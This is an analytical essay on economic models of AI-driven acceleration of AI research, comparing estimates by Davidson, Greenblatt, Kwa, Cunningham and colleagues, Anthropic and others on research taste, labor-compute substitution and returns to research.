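In the model, an AI that chooses experiments as well as the median researcher raises research effort by only 12 percent, because half of the staff already choose better ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. Making the better decision 64 percent of the time isn't the same as being better than 64 percent of researchers, but if it were, the estimated gain in research effort from the AI's taste would be about a fifth.

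Cunningham and colleagues give a formula that prices quality in copies:

N = K·C^γ

Here N is the effective number of AI researchers, K is the computing power used to run them, C is how capable they are, and γ sets how strongly capability affects N. C is e^ECI, where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. γ is estimated at about 0.15 to 0.3. A one-point increase in ECI, such as that from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8, therefore means 16 to 35 percent more effective AI researchers on the same chips.

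Their γ comes from a 2023 Epoch AI report on how far running an AI with more computing power can make up for less training. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate is out of date, and that it is a ratio of results from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of AI. It also measures how well a weaker system can match a stronger one by working longer on a test question. It doesn't show that the same trade works for choosing research directions.

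Davidson instead asks how much faster research goes when the AIs doing it come from a training run with ten times the effective compute. The median settings of his model imply a factor of about 4. He checked this by combining a survey of AI company researchers with Greenblatt's estimate of how much effective compute separates weaker experts from stronger ones. The survey asked how much replacing median colleagues with top experts would help. The check gave a factor of only about 2.2.

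Greenblatt first calculated 1.5, but a commenter noticed that he was using the wrong survey answer. The survey gave a factor of 2.5 for turning an actual company into one made up entirely of top researchers, and 6.25 for starting from a company of only median researchers. The second comparison is the right one for AI systems that improve from median to top. The corrected figure may still be low, because he assumed the company would use some of its gains to run more copies or make them think faster.

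Davidson thinks the lower figure seems wrong because it implies that training better systems would be a worse use of effort than running more copies of existing ones. If ten times the training makes research 2.2 times as fast, twice the training makes it 1.27 times as fast, whereas running twice as many copies of the old system would make it 1.32 times as fast at λ = 0.4. If ten times the training instead makes research 4 times as fast, twice the training makes it 1.52 times as fast, which is better than doubling the copies even at λ = 0.55.

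The estimates from Davidson and from Cunningham and colleagues become comparable if one converts them all into the effect of ten times the effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this adds about 15 points to a system's ECI score. At λ = 0.5:

| Estimate | Worth this many times the copies | Worth this gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, from the survey | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Davidson, median settings | 16 | 4 |
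| Cunningham and colleagues, γ = 0.15 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, γ = 0.3 | 89 | 9.4 |

The estimates differ by a factor of almost 20 for the number of copies and about 4 for speed. A forecast that reports the equivalent number of researchers will therefore look far more uncertain than one that reports equivalent speed, even if both are based on the same evidence.

### Whether numbers can replace a good choice of question

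All of these methods assume that quality trades against quantity at a constant rate as AI improves. A commenter argued to Davidson that a few months after full automation, the best AI researchers might be making advances that no number of people could make in the same time, and that data on human teams contain nothing like that. For example, someone who had read and understood the entire internet might easily find ideas that everyone else had missed.

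Davidson agreed that much of the progress, and probably most of it, would come from smarter AIs. To account for this, he estimates how many extra staff a small improvement in quality is worth, then extrapolates. If staff who are one standard deviation better are worth three times as many staff and make progress 1.5 times as fast, he assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies both numbers by the same factors. Researchers good enough to make progress ten times as fast then count as about 500 times as many ordinary researchers, although in reality perhaps no number of ordinary researchers could keep up with them.

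Davidson accepts that both this translation and the assumption that extra copies help without limit are unrealistic. He hopes the two errors roughly cancel, because the "copies" in his model mostly stand for smarter AIs. This works if the 500 is only a step in calculating a speed, but not if someone takes it literally, for example by comparing it with the number of copies the chips can run. Trammell's ceiling applies to real copies and has no obvious bearing on Davidson's imaginary ones.

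A survey of 12 people gives a little support to the assumption that every standard deviation is worth the same. The gain in taste per standard deviation was about the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. This evidence doesn't extend beyond the best human researchers. Kwa points out that, on the AI Futures scale, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have research ideas about 50 times as good, and says he has no idea whether that is right. The developers reply that the full model limits taste, so it grows more slowly than this at high levels. Davidson suspects that the gains may rise near the top, because the very best researcher has no competition for ideas that only they can see. Comparing the tenth-best researcher with the best could test this.

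More researchers can make up for worse choices of question if there is enough compute to test their ideas. Suppose an average researcher has a 1 percent chance of choosing a question that leads to a breakthrough, and an outstanding one has a 50 percent chance. If the average researchers choose independently, 69 of them together have the same 50 percent chance. But they have to test 69 ideas where the outstanding researcher tests one, so they need far more experiment compute. If the company's chips can test only ten ideas, its chance with average researchers is below 10 percent, however many it employs.

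If 60 percent of breakthroughs come from questions that no average researcher would think of, even unlimited average researchers and unlimited chips give the company only a 40 percent chance of a breakthrough, and adding more of either won't match the outstanding researcher. Copies of a single AI are especially likely to have this problem because they share blind spots. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr, who thought differently, may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have. He expects companies will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says today's are much less varied.

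Kwa also doubts that a company's taste is the average of its researchers' taste, as the AI Futures Model assumes. On his figures, the top 0.3 percent of researchers have a taste of about 3.7, so a company of 1,000 would lose less than 1 percent of its average taste if it replaced its three best researchers with median ones. He thinks the best researchers contribute much more than that because they set the direction for everyone else. If he is right, an AI adds less than the table of taste levels implies when it overtakes most of the staff, and much more once it also overtakes the few people who set the direction.

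One of the developers said they had meant to replace the average but ran out of time. A more faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and AI controls, which would make the model much more complicated. The average also leaves out the possibility that people and AIs have different strengths and choose better questions together than either would alone. Kwa thinks experiments on research taste are now possible and that someone should run them.

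## From equivalent labor to the current pace of progress

AI tools that speed up a company's researchers don't give it more chips for testing their ideas, so the next conversion combines serial labor with experiment compute to get research effort. At any one moment, algorithmic progress speeds up by the same factor as research effort.

### Labor to the power of 0.55

Greenblatt gives a simple version of the function in the April 2026 post for Redwood Research that also contains his estimate of Anthropic's uplift. He starts with a case that needs no formula. If everyone at a company worked X times as fast and the company also had X times as much experiment compute, research would go X times as fast. A Cobb-Douglas function has this property if its exponents add up to 1, and he chooses:

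research effort = serial labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If serial labor quadruples and compute stays the same, research effort and algorithmic progress rise by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Greenblatt thinks about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, which AI labor doesn't speed up. The overall multiplier on AI progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75.

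To double overall progress, the algorithmic part has to go 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. That takes 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3 times the serial labor.

Greenblatt isn't sure about the exponents and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 on labor somewhat plausible:

| Exponent on labor | Algorithmic progress with 4× labor | Overall progress with 4× labor | Labor needed to double overall progress |
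|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 21× |
| 0.55 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 5.3× |
| 0.7 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 3.7× |

The labor needed to double progress varies almost sixfold over this range, but the speedup from a given amount of labor varies much less. With Greenblatt's estimate of 1.55 for Anthropic's serial labor equivalent, overall progress would be 1.18 times as fast, with a range of 1.09 to 1.24. With Kwa's estimate of 2.5, it would be 1.44 times as fast, with a range of 1.21 to 1.60.

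If algorithms supplied half of AI progress rather than two-thirds, doubling the overall pace would take 7.4 times the labor instead of 5.3 times.

The labor in this formula is serial, so if a company's AI is worth four times its headcount and λ is 0.5, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 1.31 rather than 1.76.

The formula can also be used to calculate the labor equivalent implied by an estimated speedup. METR later estimated that AI alone made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which would take a serial labor equivalent of about 3.7, well above the 1.5 to 2.5 that seemed most likely for spring 2026. The gap is a little wider than this, because METR compared progress with the period before October 2025, when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI. But at the bottom of METR's confidence interval, and with AI still responsible for 80 percent of the acceleration, the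 formula gives a labor equivalent of 2.35, which is within the likely range.

Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about 30-fold in either input. Beyond that, research might behave more like a CES function in which compute is a bottleneck.

### Experiment throughput and its ceiling

The AI Futures Project uses such a function. Its model combines coding labor and experiment compute into what the project calls experiment throughput, then multiplies this by research taste:

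throughput = [α·C^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

research effort = taste × throughput

L is serial coding labor, after the model's crowding penalty. C is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, because doubling the number of experiments that run side by side less than doubles their value. α is the weight on compute. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155, so σ is about 0.87 and the two inputs are slight complements.

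As in the formula for task shares, when ρ is negative, the labor term approaches zero as labor grows without limit, so throughput can never exceed α^(1/ρ) × C. At that limit, the company writes the code for its experiments instantly and its chips are always busy, so more coding labor doesn't increase throughput.

The height of the ceiling depends heavily on α. The developers' 90 percent confidence interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to 201 times the normal pace. The table shows throughput at both ends of this interval and at 20, an illustrative value in between, if L and C are both 1 without AI:

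| Serial coding labor | Ceiling of 2 | Ceiling of 20 | Ceiling of 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.14 | 1.62 | 2.10 |
| 10× | 1.22 | 2.14 | 3.28 |
| 100× | 1.41 | 3.88 | 8.78 |

Throughput approaches its ceiling very slowly because ρ is close to zero. With a ceiling of 201, a hundredfold increase in serial coding labor raises throughput less than ninefold. At λ = 0.5, that hundredfold increase takes 10,000 times as much coding labor. A fourfold increase in serial coding labor raises throughput by a factor of 2.10, almost the same as Greenblatt's formula gives. Kwa describes the Cobb-Douglas function as similar to what the AI Futures Project assumes, which is right for present amounts of labor if the ceiling is high. If the ceiling is as low as 2, AI coding has already delivered a good part of the speedup it can ever give.

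The ceiling on how much research effort unlimited coding labor can produce doesn't apply to taste, and doubling taste doubles that ceiling. The AI Futures Project therefore expects further improvements in coding automation to matter less and less, and most of the fastest takeoffs to come from improvements in taste. Lifland adds that companies with vast amounts of labor could move to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. The model leaves this out, which probably makes its ceiling too low.

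### Anthropic's tenfold claim

In the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic combines the roughly fourfold uplift that its staff reported with its best estimates of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, and gets an overall progress multiplier below 2. Anthropic estimates that uplift would have to be roughly ten times larger than what it observed to produce a multiplier of 2.

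Ten times larger would be about 40. Greenblatt is very skeptical of this, if uplift means serial labor acceleration. His own formula requires 5.3, and he understands that the AI Futures Model requires about 8. Anthropic hasn't published the elasticity it used, but one can infer it. If two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms, the three requirements imply these exponents on labor:

| Source | Uplift needed to double overall progress | Implied exponent on labor | Overall progress with 4× labor |
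|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 5.3 | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| AI Futures Model, according to Greenblatt | about 8 | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| Anthropic | about 40 | 0.25 | 1.27 |

One way to reconcile them is to accept the low exponent of 0.25. This is below Greenblatt's range, but the AI Futures formula also gives a requirement of 40 if the ceiling on coding labor is about 10, and that ceiling is well inside the developers' interval. Anthropic would then believe that compute limits its research more than Greenblatt thinks.

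Anthropic's uplift may also be closer to a headcount multiplier than a speed multiplier. Its system card treats a doubling of headcount and a doubling of productivity per person alike, stating that neither would double the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, 40 times the headcount is equivalent to 6.3 times the speed, which falls between Greenblatt's 5.3 and the AI Futures Model's 8. The surveyed uplift of 4 would become a serial labor equivalent of 2, in the middle of the plausible range for that spring. This reading fits the numbers best, but the survey asked people about their own output, and the system card doesn't confirm that Anthropic interpreted the answers as headcount.

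Alternatively, Greenblatt suggests that staff might answer 40 on the survey when progress had really doubled. The survey would then overstate the labor equivalent about 7.5-fold, compared with about 2.6-fold today if his estimate of 1.55 is right. The overstatement could plausibly grow that much as AI makes it worthwhile to do more tasks that nobody would do by hand.

A company also needs more labor to sustain a doubled pace of progress for a year than for a week. Anthropic's threshold is roughly two years of progress in one, and its system card cites diminishing returns to research effort as one reason why doubling labor isn't enough to meet it.

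These readings all put the multiplier from Mythos Preview at about 1.3, except Greenblatt's, which puts it at about 1.2. They differ little on the current pace but widely on how much more labor it would take to double the pace.

Anthropic also tried to measure the pace directly. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score and found that its models' scores had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the start of the faster period. After interviewing the people involved, who said the AI models of the time had given them little help, it attributed the change to advances by human researchers. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public. Staff had made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution, but when the company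 followed up, the contributions turned out to be smaller than people had thought, or different in kind.

Anthropic also argues that even if AI had caused the acceleration, earlier models would be responsible, since Mythos Preview hadn't yet helped to build anything. Greenblatt thinks this reasoning is backward, because if weaker models had sped research up a great deal, one should expect Mythos Preview to speed it up even more.

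### Reading the exponent from a budget

Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result from economics to estimate the exponent on labor. If a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it wants, the elasticity of research effort with respect to each input equals that input's share of spending.

Suppose the imaginary company spends $400 million a year on its researchers and $600 million on experiment compute. Raising labor by 1 percent would cost $4 million, and raising compute by 1 percent would cost $6 million. The last dollar spent on each input must add the same research effort, because otherwise the company would move money from one to the other. So 1 percent more labor must add two-thirds as much research effort as 1 percent more compute. Together they add 1 percent, so the elasticities are 0.4 for labor and 0.6 for compute.

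Published estimates of labor's share range from about one-third to 0.7. According to The Information, a technology news outlet, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives labor a share of 0.41. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay accounts for about a third of the cost of training AI models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) likewise puts the elasticity for compute at about two-thirds. With an exponent of one-third on labor, doubling overall progress would take nearly 16 times the labor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, the labor share of research spending in general, but most research uses far less computing power than AI research does.

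These shares can't go straight into Greenblatt's formula, because salaries pay for headcount and his exponent applies to speed. If λ is 0.5, an extra 1 percent of headcount has the same effect as only half a percent more speed, so the exponent on speed must be larger than the spending share. With OpenAI's figures, the exponent is 0.58, close to Greenblatt's 0.55. If compute also has diminishing returns, as in the AI Futures Model, the exponent is 0.48.

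The rule can fail in several ways:

- The company may misjudge what its inputs are worth. Cunningham and colleagues point out that spending shares then reveal what the company believes about them, which is still informative.
- The company may be unable to buy more at the going price. If it would gladly hire another hundred excellent researchers at current salaries and can't find them, labor is worth more to it than its share of spending implies. The same goes for chips that it has ordered and not yet received.
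- The accounts may leave things out. If OpenAI's $700 million were only base salaries, and these made up 40 percent of total pay, labor's share would be 64 percent instead of 41.
- Shares change as the mix of inputs changes. In a CES function with ρ = −0.155 and a labor share of one half, the elasticity of labor falls to 0.41 when serial labor has grown tenfold and to 0.33 when it has grown a hundredfold.

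The last problem is the most serious for forecasts. We can use a company's budget to work out what slightly more labor would do now, but forecasters want to know what a hundred times more would do, and for that they need to know how well labor substitutes for compute.

### Whether labor can stand in for compute

Researchers with plenty of time can design experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and stop bad ones early, but they still need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI argued that if research labor and compute are complements, a software-only acceleration can last only until compute becomes the bottleneck. It knew of no good estimate of this relationship for AI research, so it pointed to a study of American manufacturing that found capital and labor were complements.

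Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. The manufacturing estimate corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If labor and compute start with equal weights, unlimited labor can then make research at most 5.7 times as fast.

Discussing Davidson's argument in 2025, Greenblatt objected that this calculation assumes today's mix of labor and compute is special. As in the SlowCorp discussion, he imagined a company with far less labor, this time a single slow researcher with all of today's chips. He also imagined the reverse, a company with today's researchers whose only computer is a man with an abacus. The same formula would imply that the best chips in the world could make this second company's research only 5.7 times as fast.

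Davidson didn't find these cases convincing. If only an abacus were available, an extra researcher would be worth almost nothing, so nobody would give labor and compute equal weights. He thought equal weights were roughly right for today's companies because they pay very high salaries for the best researchers, who still ask for more compute.

Davidson found Greenblatt's historical argument stronger. Greenblatt estimated that the compute available for experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million since 2012, while serial labor, adjusted for quality, had grown perhaps a hundredfold. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs have equal weights now, labor's elasticity in 2012 must have been about 0.004. Doubling the number of AI researchers in 2012 would then have made almost no difference, which is hard to believe. The AI Futures Project's ρ of −0.155 implies an elasticity of about 0.1, which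 is low but not ridiculous. Davidson concluded that anyone who uses this function should set ρ above −0.2, which raises the ceiling from 5.7 to at least 32.

But Davidson thought a different version of the function could still work. Researchers may need experiments large enough to show how a method will behave in the biggest current systems. The number of these experiments a company can run depends on its compute divided by the size of its largest training run, and both have grown enormously. He guesses that this number has fallen slightly over the past decade, while effective labor has grown about tenfold. With ρ = −0.4, labor's elasticity would then have dropped only from about 0.7 to 0.5. This version also explains why companies keep spending more on chips even as chips get cheaper, since they have to buy far more compute just to run the same number of large experiments.

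Greenblatt's best reply to this version imagined a company of slow-thinking aliens, like those in the SlowCorp discussion. If large experiments and labor were strong complements, these aliens would have no use for more compute, because they couldn't write the code for all the experiments their existing compute could run. Davidson agreed that this was implausible, since the aliens could at least let the extra chips search through designs automatically. He considered this the strongest argument against his version, but not a decisive one.

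Another participant pointed out that historical quantities alone can't settle the matter, because compute has also become much cheaper. Unless two inputs are perfect complements, companies will buy relatively more of the one whose price falls. How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years. For each company-year, they estimated the number of staff, their average pay, the rental price of chips and the amount of research compute. They checked how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as pay rose relative to the price of compute. If the price of compute relative to pay falls to a tenth, a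 company with σ = 1 will buy ten times as much compute per person, and one with σ = 0 will buy the same amount per person as before.

They got a σ of 2.58, which makes labor and compute easy substitutes. Then they replaced research compute with the number of experiments the company could run at the scale of its largest models, much as Davidson does, and got −0.10. Theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more large-scale experiments.

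The contradiction arises because raw compute became much cheaper, while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Companies shifted their spending toward both. The shift toward raw compute would make sense if it could replace labor, and the shift toward frontier-scale experiments would make sense if companies couldn't do without them.

The second estimate is also weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which partly explains why the equation fits the data so well. The data for the first estimate are better, but adding training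 compute to the equation changed the result, which Whitfill and Wu note shouldn't happen if that version were correct. All four companies bought more chips every year, so their data are weak evidence of what any of them would have done otherwise.

All but the most extreme of these values imply nearly the same current pace of progress. If a company's serial labor equivalent is 2.5 and labor and compute start with equal weights, algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of 1.58 with a Cobb-Douglas function, 1.56 at ρ = −0.155, and 1.52 at ρ = −0.4. Only a σ near zero would change this, by eliminating the speedup.

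An experiment could be more informative than another decade of company accounts. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labor as well, perhaps using AI workers in place of people to reduce the cost. They also propose a much cheaper method: asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

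### One stock of chips for experiments and AI workers

The calculations so far hold experiment compute fixed, but AI workers also use chips. If the imaginary company gives them 20 percent of its research chips, research effort in Greenblatt's formula falls by about 10 percent before counting the AI's work. The AI must raise serial labor by a factor of 1.2 to offset that loss. If it doubles serial labor, effort rises by a factor of 1.32 instead of 1.46.

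OpenAI has been shifting its compute in this direction. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI systems that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started below 1 percent, but OpenAI didn't say where it ended up. If it went from 0.1 to 10 percent, and all of the added compute came from experiments, the AI coders would need to make OpenAI's staff only about 9 percent faster for the shift to be worth it.

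Cunningham and colleagues take the rise as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. Under the spending-share rule, the rise shows that OpenAI believes this. It may also reflect a period when the company still had many untried uses for AI coders, and it doesn't measure how much research the extra coding produced.

If AI could do all of the research work, the company could divide its research chips freely between AI workers and experiments. With Greenblatt's exponents and λ = 0.5, it would get the most research by giving about 38 percent of the chips to AI workers. This share doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. More capable AI workers would produce more labor on the same chips, but the company would have no reason to shift more chips from experiments to AI workers.

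Few models let the split of compute between uses change. The AI Futures Model gives training, experiments and AI coders fixed percentages of the company's compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the compute that replaces human thinking and leaves the division of compute among all uses to future research. Cunningham and colleagues treat AI workers as a third input, alongside people and experiments, but found no public data on what any AI company spends on them.

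## How long a speedup lasts

At first, a jump in research effort speeds up algorithmic progress by the same factor, but faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. The speedup therefore shrinks unless research effort keeps growing faster than it did before.

Economists usually describe this with a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the technology of a whole economy. Applied to AI research, this returns-to-research function is:

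dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

S is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and dS/dt is how fast S is rising. The growth rate of efficiency is (dS/dt)/S = R/S^β, so β sets how quickly progress gets harder. If β is 0, a constant effort produces the same percentage growth forever. If β is 1, a company whose algorithms have become twice as efficient needs twice the effort to keep up the same percentage growth. If β is 2, it needs four times the effort.

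### A one-time jump in effort

Suppose efficiency triples every year and β is 1, so research effort must also be tripling every year. One day, AI makes the company's effort four times as large, and effort then resumes tripling every year from its new level.

With β = 1, the formula becomes dS/dt = R, so the gain in efficiency over any period is just the total effort spent in it. In the first year without AI, S would have risen from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. Four times the effort produces a gain of 8, so S reaches 9. Progress slows down from there:

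| Time since the jump | Speed of progress, compared with no AI | Efficiency, compared with no AI | Lead over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1.0 | None |
| 3 months | 2.3 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.3 | 9 months |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 3.0 | 12 months |
| 2 years | 1.1 | 3.7 | 14 months |
| Eventually | 1.0 | 4.0 | 15 months |

The immediate multiplier is 4 and the lasting multiplier is 1, even though the company continues to do four times as much research as it would have without AI. It retains a fourfold gain in efficiency, equal to about 1.26 years of normal progress.

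The lead from a jump in research effort always equals the time effort would otherwise have taken to grow by the same factor. If β is 0.5, effort has to grow only 1.7-fold a year to triple efficiency every year. A fourfold jump in effort then gives a lead of 2.5 years and eventually makes the algorithms 16 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If β is 2, effort has to grow ninefold a year, so the same jump gives a lead of about seven and a half months and only doubles efficiency. The imaginary company doubles its efficiency every year, so its 1.4-fold rise in effort would give it a lead of about half a year if β is 1.

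Over the first year, progress in the table averages only twice its normal pace, although effort is four times as large. This may help explain why Anthropic's estimate of the labor needed to double the pace of AI progress is so much higher than Greenblatt's. In his estimate, 5.3 times the serial labor doubles the pace only at the moment the labor arrives, whereas Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one. Assuming Greenblatt's exponents, β = 1, and efficiency that normally triples every year, reaching that threshold takes about 7.3 times the normal effort throughout the year, or 37 times the serial labor. That is close to the roughly 40 times that Anthropic's system card implies, but the match could be a coincidence, since with β = 0.5 it would take only about 13 times the serial labor.

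### When the labor equivalent keeps growing

In the long run, the growth rate of efficiency settles at the growth rate of research effort divided by β. A lasting speedup therefore requires effort to grow faster, not just to be higher. Full automation could make effort grow faster, because a company's research labor would then grow with its chips and algorithms instead of with hiring.

Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, works out how much faster progress would go if compute keeps growing at a constant rate. The calculator has five inputs:

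- g_L, the growth rate of the number of human researchers today
- g_C, the growth rate of compute, which stays the same after automation
- γ, how strongly growth in compute raises the productivity of AI researchers (not the γ that Cunningham and colleagues use to price capability in copies)
- α, labor's share of software research
- r_cog, how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labor, if experiment compute stays fixed

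Research labor grows at g_L before automation. Davidson gives the rate after automation as γ × g_C. More compute lets a company both run more AI researchers and train better ones, so this formula is correct only if γ includes both effects.

Suppose the imaginary company's staff, compute and algorithmic efficiency all double every year, with α = 0.5 and β = 1. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of compute brings two doublings of labor, one from extra copies and one from better training. Effort then grows by 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 doublings a year instead of 1.

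Better algorithms also let the same chips do more research. Each doubling of efficiency adds a doubling of labor, which adds half a doubling of effort. So the 1.5 doublings lead to 0.75 more, then 0.375 more, and so on, for a total of 3 doublings a year. In general, this feedback multiplies algorithmic progress by 1/(1 − r_cog), where r_cog is 0.5 here. Algorithmic progress ends up three times as fast as before automation. Compute still doubles once a year, so total progress rises from 2 doublings a year to 4, an overall multiplier of 2.

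With his quick guesses for the inputs, Davidson gets a 3.3-fold speedup in software progress and a 2.1-fold speedup overall, assuming software accounts for half of AI progress. The result depends heavily on r_cog. In the company's case, raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise the lasting multiplier on algorithmic progress from 3 to 7.5. If compute grew only half as fast after automation, the multiplier would fall from 3 to 1.5.

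These figures exclude the jump in labor when automation arrives. Forethought estimates that this jump would initially make progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Progress could therefore start out eight times as fast and then settle at about three times as fast.

If r_cog is above 1, progress doesn't settle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a fixed stock of chips that can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the arithmetic gives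 infinite progress after eight months. The dividing line is twice as many papers for each successive doubling, which corresponds to β = 1 when labor is the only input.

Physical limits would stop the second case before then, and progress in the first could still be fast for a while. In another of Forethought's examples, software efficiency doubles in the first month, and each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before. Software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year.

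### Estimating the return from past growth

In the long run, efficiency grows at the growth rate of effort divided by β, so the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth is 1/β. This ratio is the return to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time effort doubles.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, start from an input they can count, such as researchers, and raise it to the power λ to get effort. The return then becomes λ/β. They compare the simple division with statistical methods that allow for random variation in progress:

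| Field | Input | Return from statistical methods | Return from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 1.66 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors of papers | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 1.51 |
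| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests run | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | 2.4 |

The ranges in the first four rows are 90 percent intervals. Each of these estimates relies on a single average rate of progress for its field, so Erdil and colleagues' starting assumptions affect the results.

Stockfish has far better data, with 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024, but the two methods still disagree by almost a factor of three. Its efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its tests by 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives the 2.4. This division is reliable only when both have grown steadily for long enough to reach a balance, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

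When growth is nearly smooth, researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β but not λ or β separately. American productivity and the number of American researchers rose so closely together from 1948 to 2014 that 67 years of data provide about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity.

The historical data give a rough estimate of the lasting gain from adding researchers but barely constrain the immediate speedup. If a field's headcount jumps fourfold, the immediate speedup is 4^λ, and efficiency eventually rises by a factor of 4^r. In computer vision, the estimated r implies an eventual gain of about 7 times, with a range of 3 to 29. The 90 percent interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0, so the immediate speedup could be anywhere from 1.5 times to several thousand times.

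Forethought starts from the computer vision estimate and raises it twice, perhaps by a factor of two each time. The first increase is because techniques applied after training multiply the gains from better training, and the second is because measures of efficiency miss new capabilities. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which Forethought cuts to 0.5 to 2 for a company with a fixed amount of compute. The range for β is also 0.5 to 2, so it includes both progress that fizzles out and progress that accelerates.

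### Why AI researchers may have a different return

Past researchers had more chips to work with every year, so an estimate that counts only people includes the chips' contribution in the return to labor. Suppose staff, chips and efficiency all triple every year, and labor and compute each have an exponent of 0.5. Counting only people gives a return of 1. But if the chips had stayed fixed, tripling the staff would have raised effort, and therefore efficiency, by a factor of only 1.7, so the return to labor alone is 0.5.

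Bigger training runs may also have kept progress easy. Each increase in scale let researchers look for methods that nobody could try before, and on a fixed stock of chips they would run out of such methods. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic efficiency in the main phase of training has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest runs but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. They add that fixed compute might matter less than this suggests, because companies that expect to have more chips next year have little reason to look for methods that work well at today's scale, and might find some if they tried.

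Headcounts can also bias the estimates the other way. If newcomers to a growing field were less skilled than the people already in it, research effort grew more slowly than the number of authors, and the true return is higher than the estimate.

AI labor may also face steeper diminishing returns than human labor. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a unit of research effort faces the same diminishing returns whether it comes from people, AI workers or experiment compute, which lets them apply a return based on human research to AI. But in METR's speedrun experiment, AI agents ran out of improvements much sooner than people did. If that is generally true, doubling AI labor achieves less than doubling human labor did.

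AI may also improve only some parts of a system. Suppose training has two steps that each make up half the cost, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. If that step becomes ten times cheaper, training costs 55 percent of what it did, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. By Amdahl's law, that factor can never exceed 2, so the acceleration is temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

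### Fifteen percent per point

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used these returns to test whether AI progress can already accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from historical data, in which ECI scores have risen about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). This calculation assumes that more efficient algorithms raise the score just as much as extra compute does, so a 1 percent improvement in efficiency adds 0.065 points. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, 0.065 points raise it by about 1 percent. With a return of 1, that is just enough to produce the next 1 percent improvement in efficiency. Any gain above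 15 percent per point would make progress accelerate on its own.

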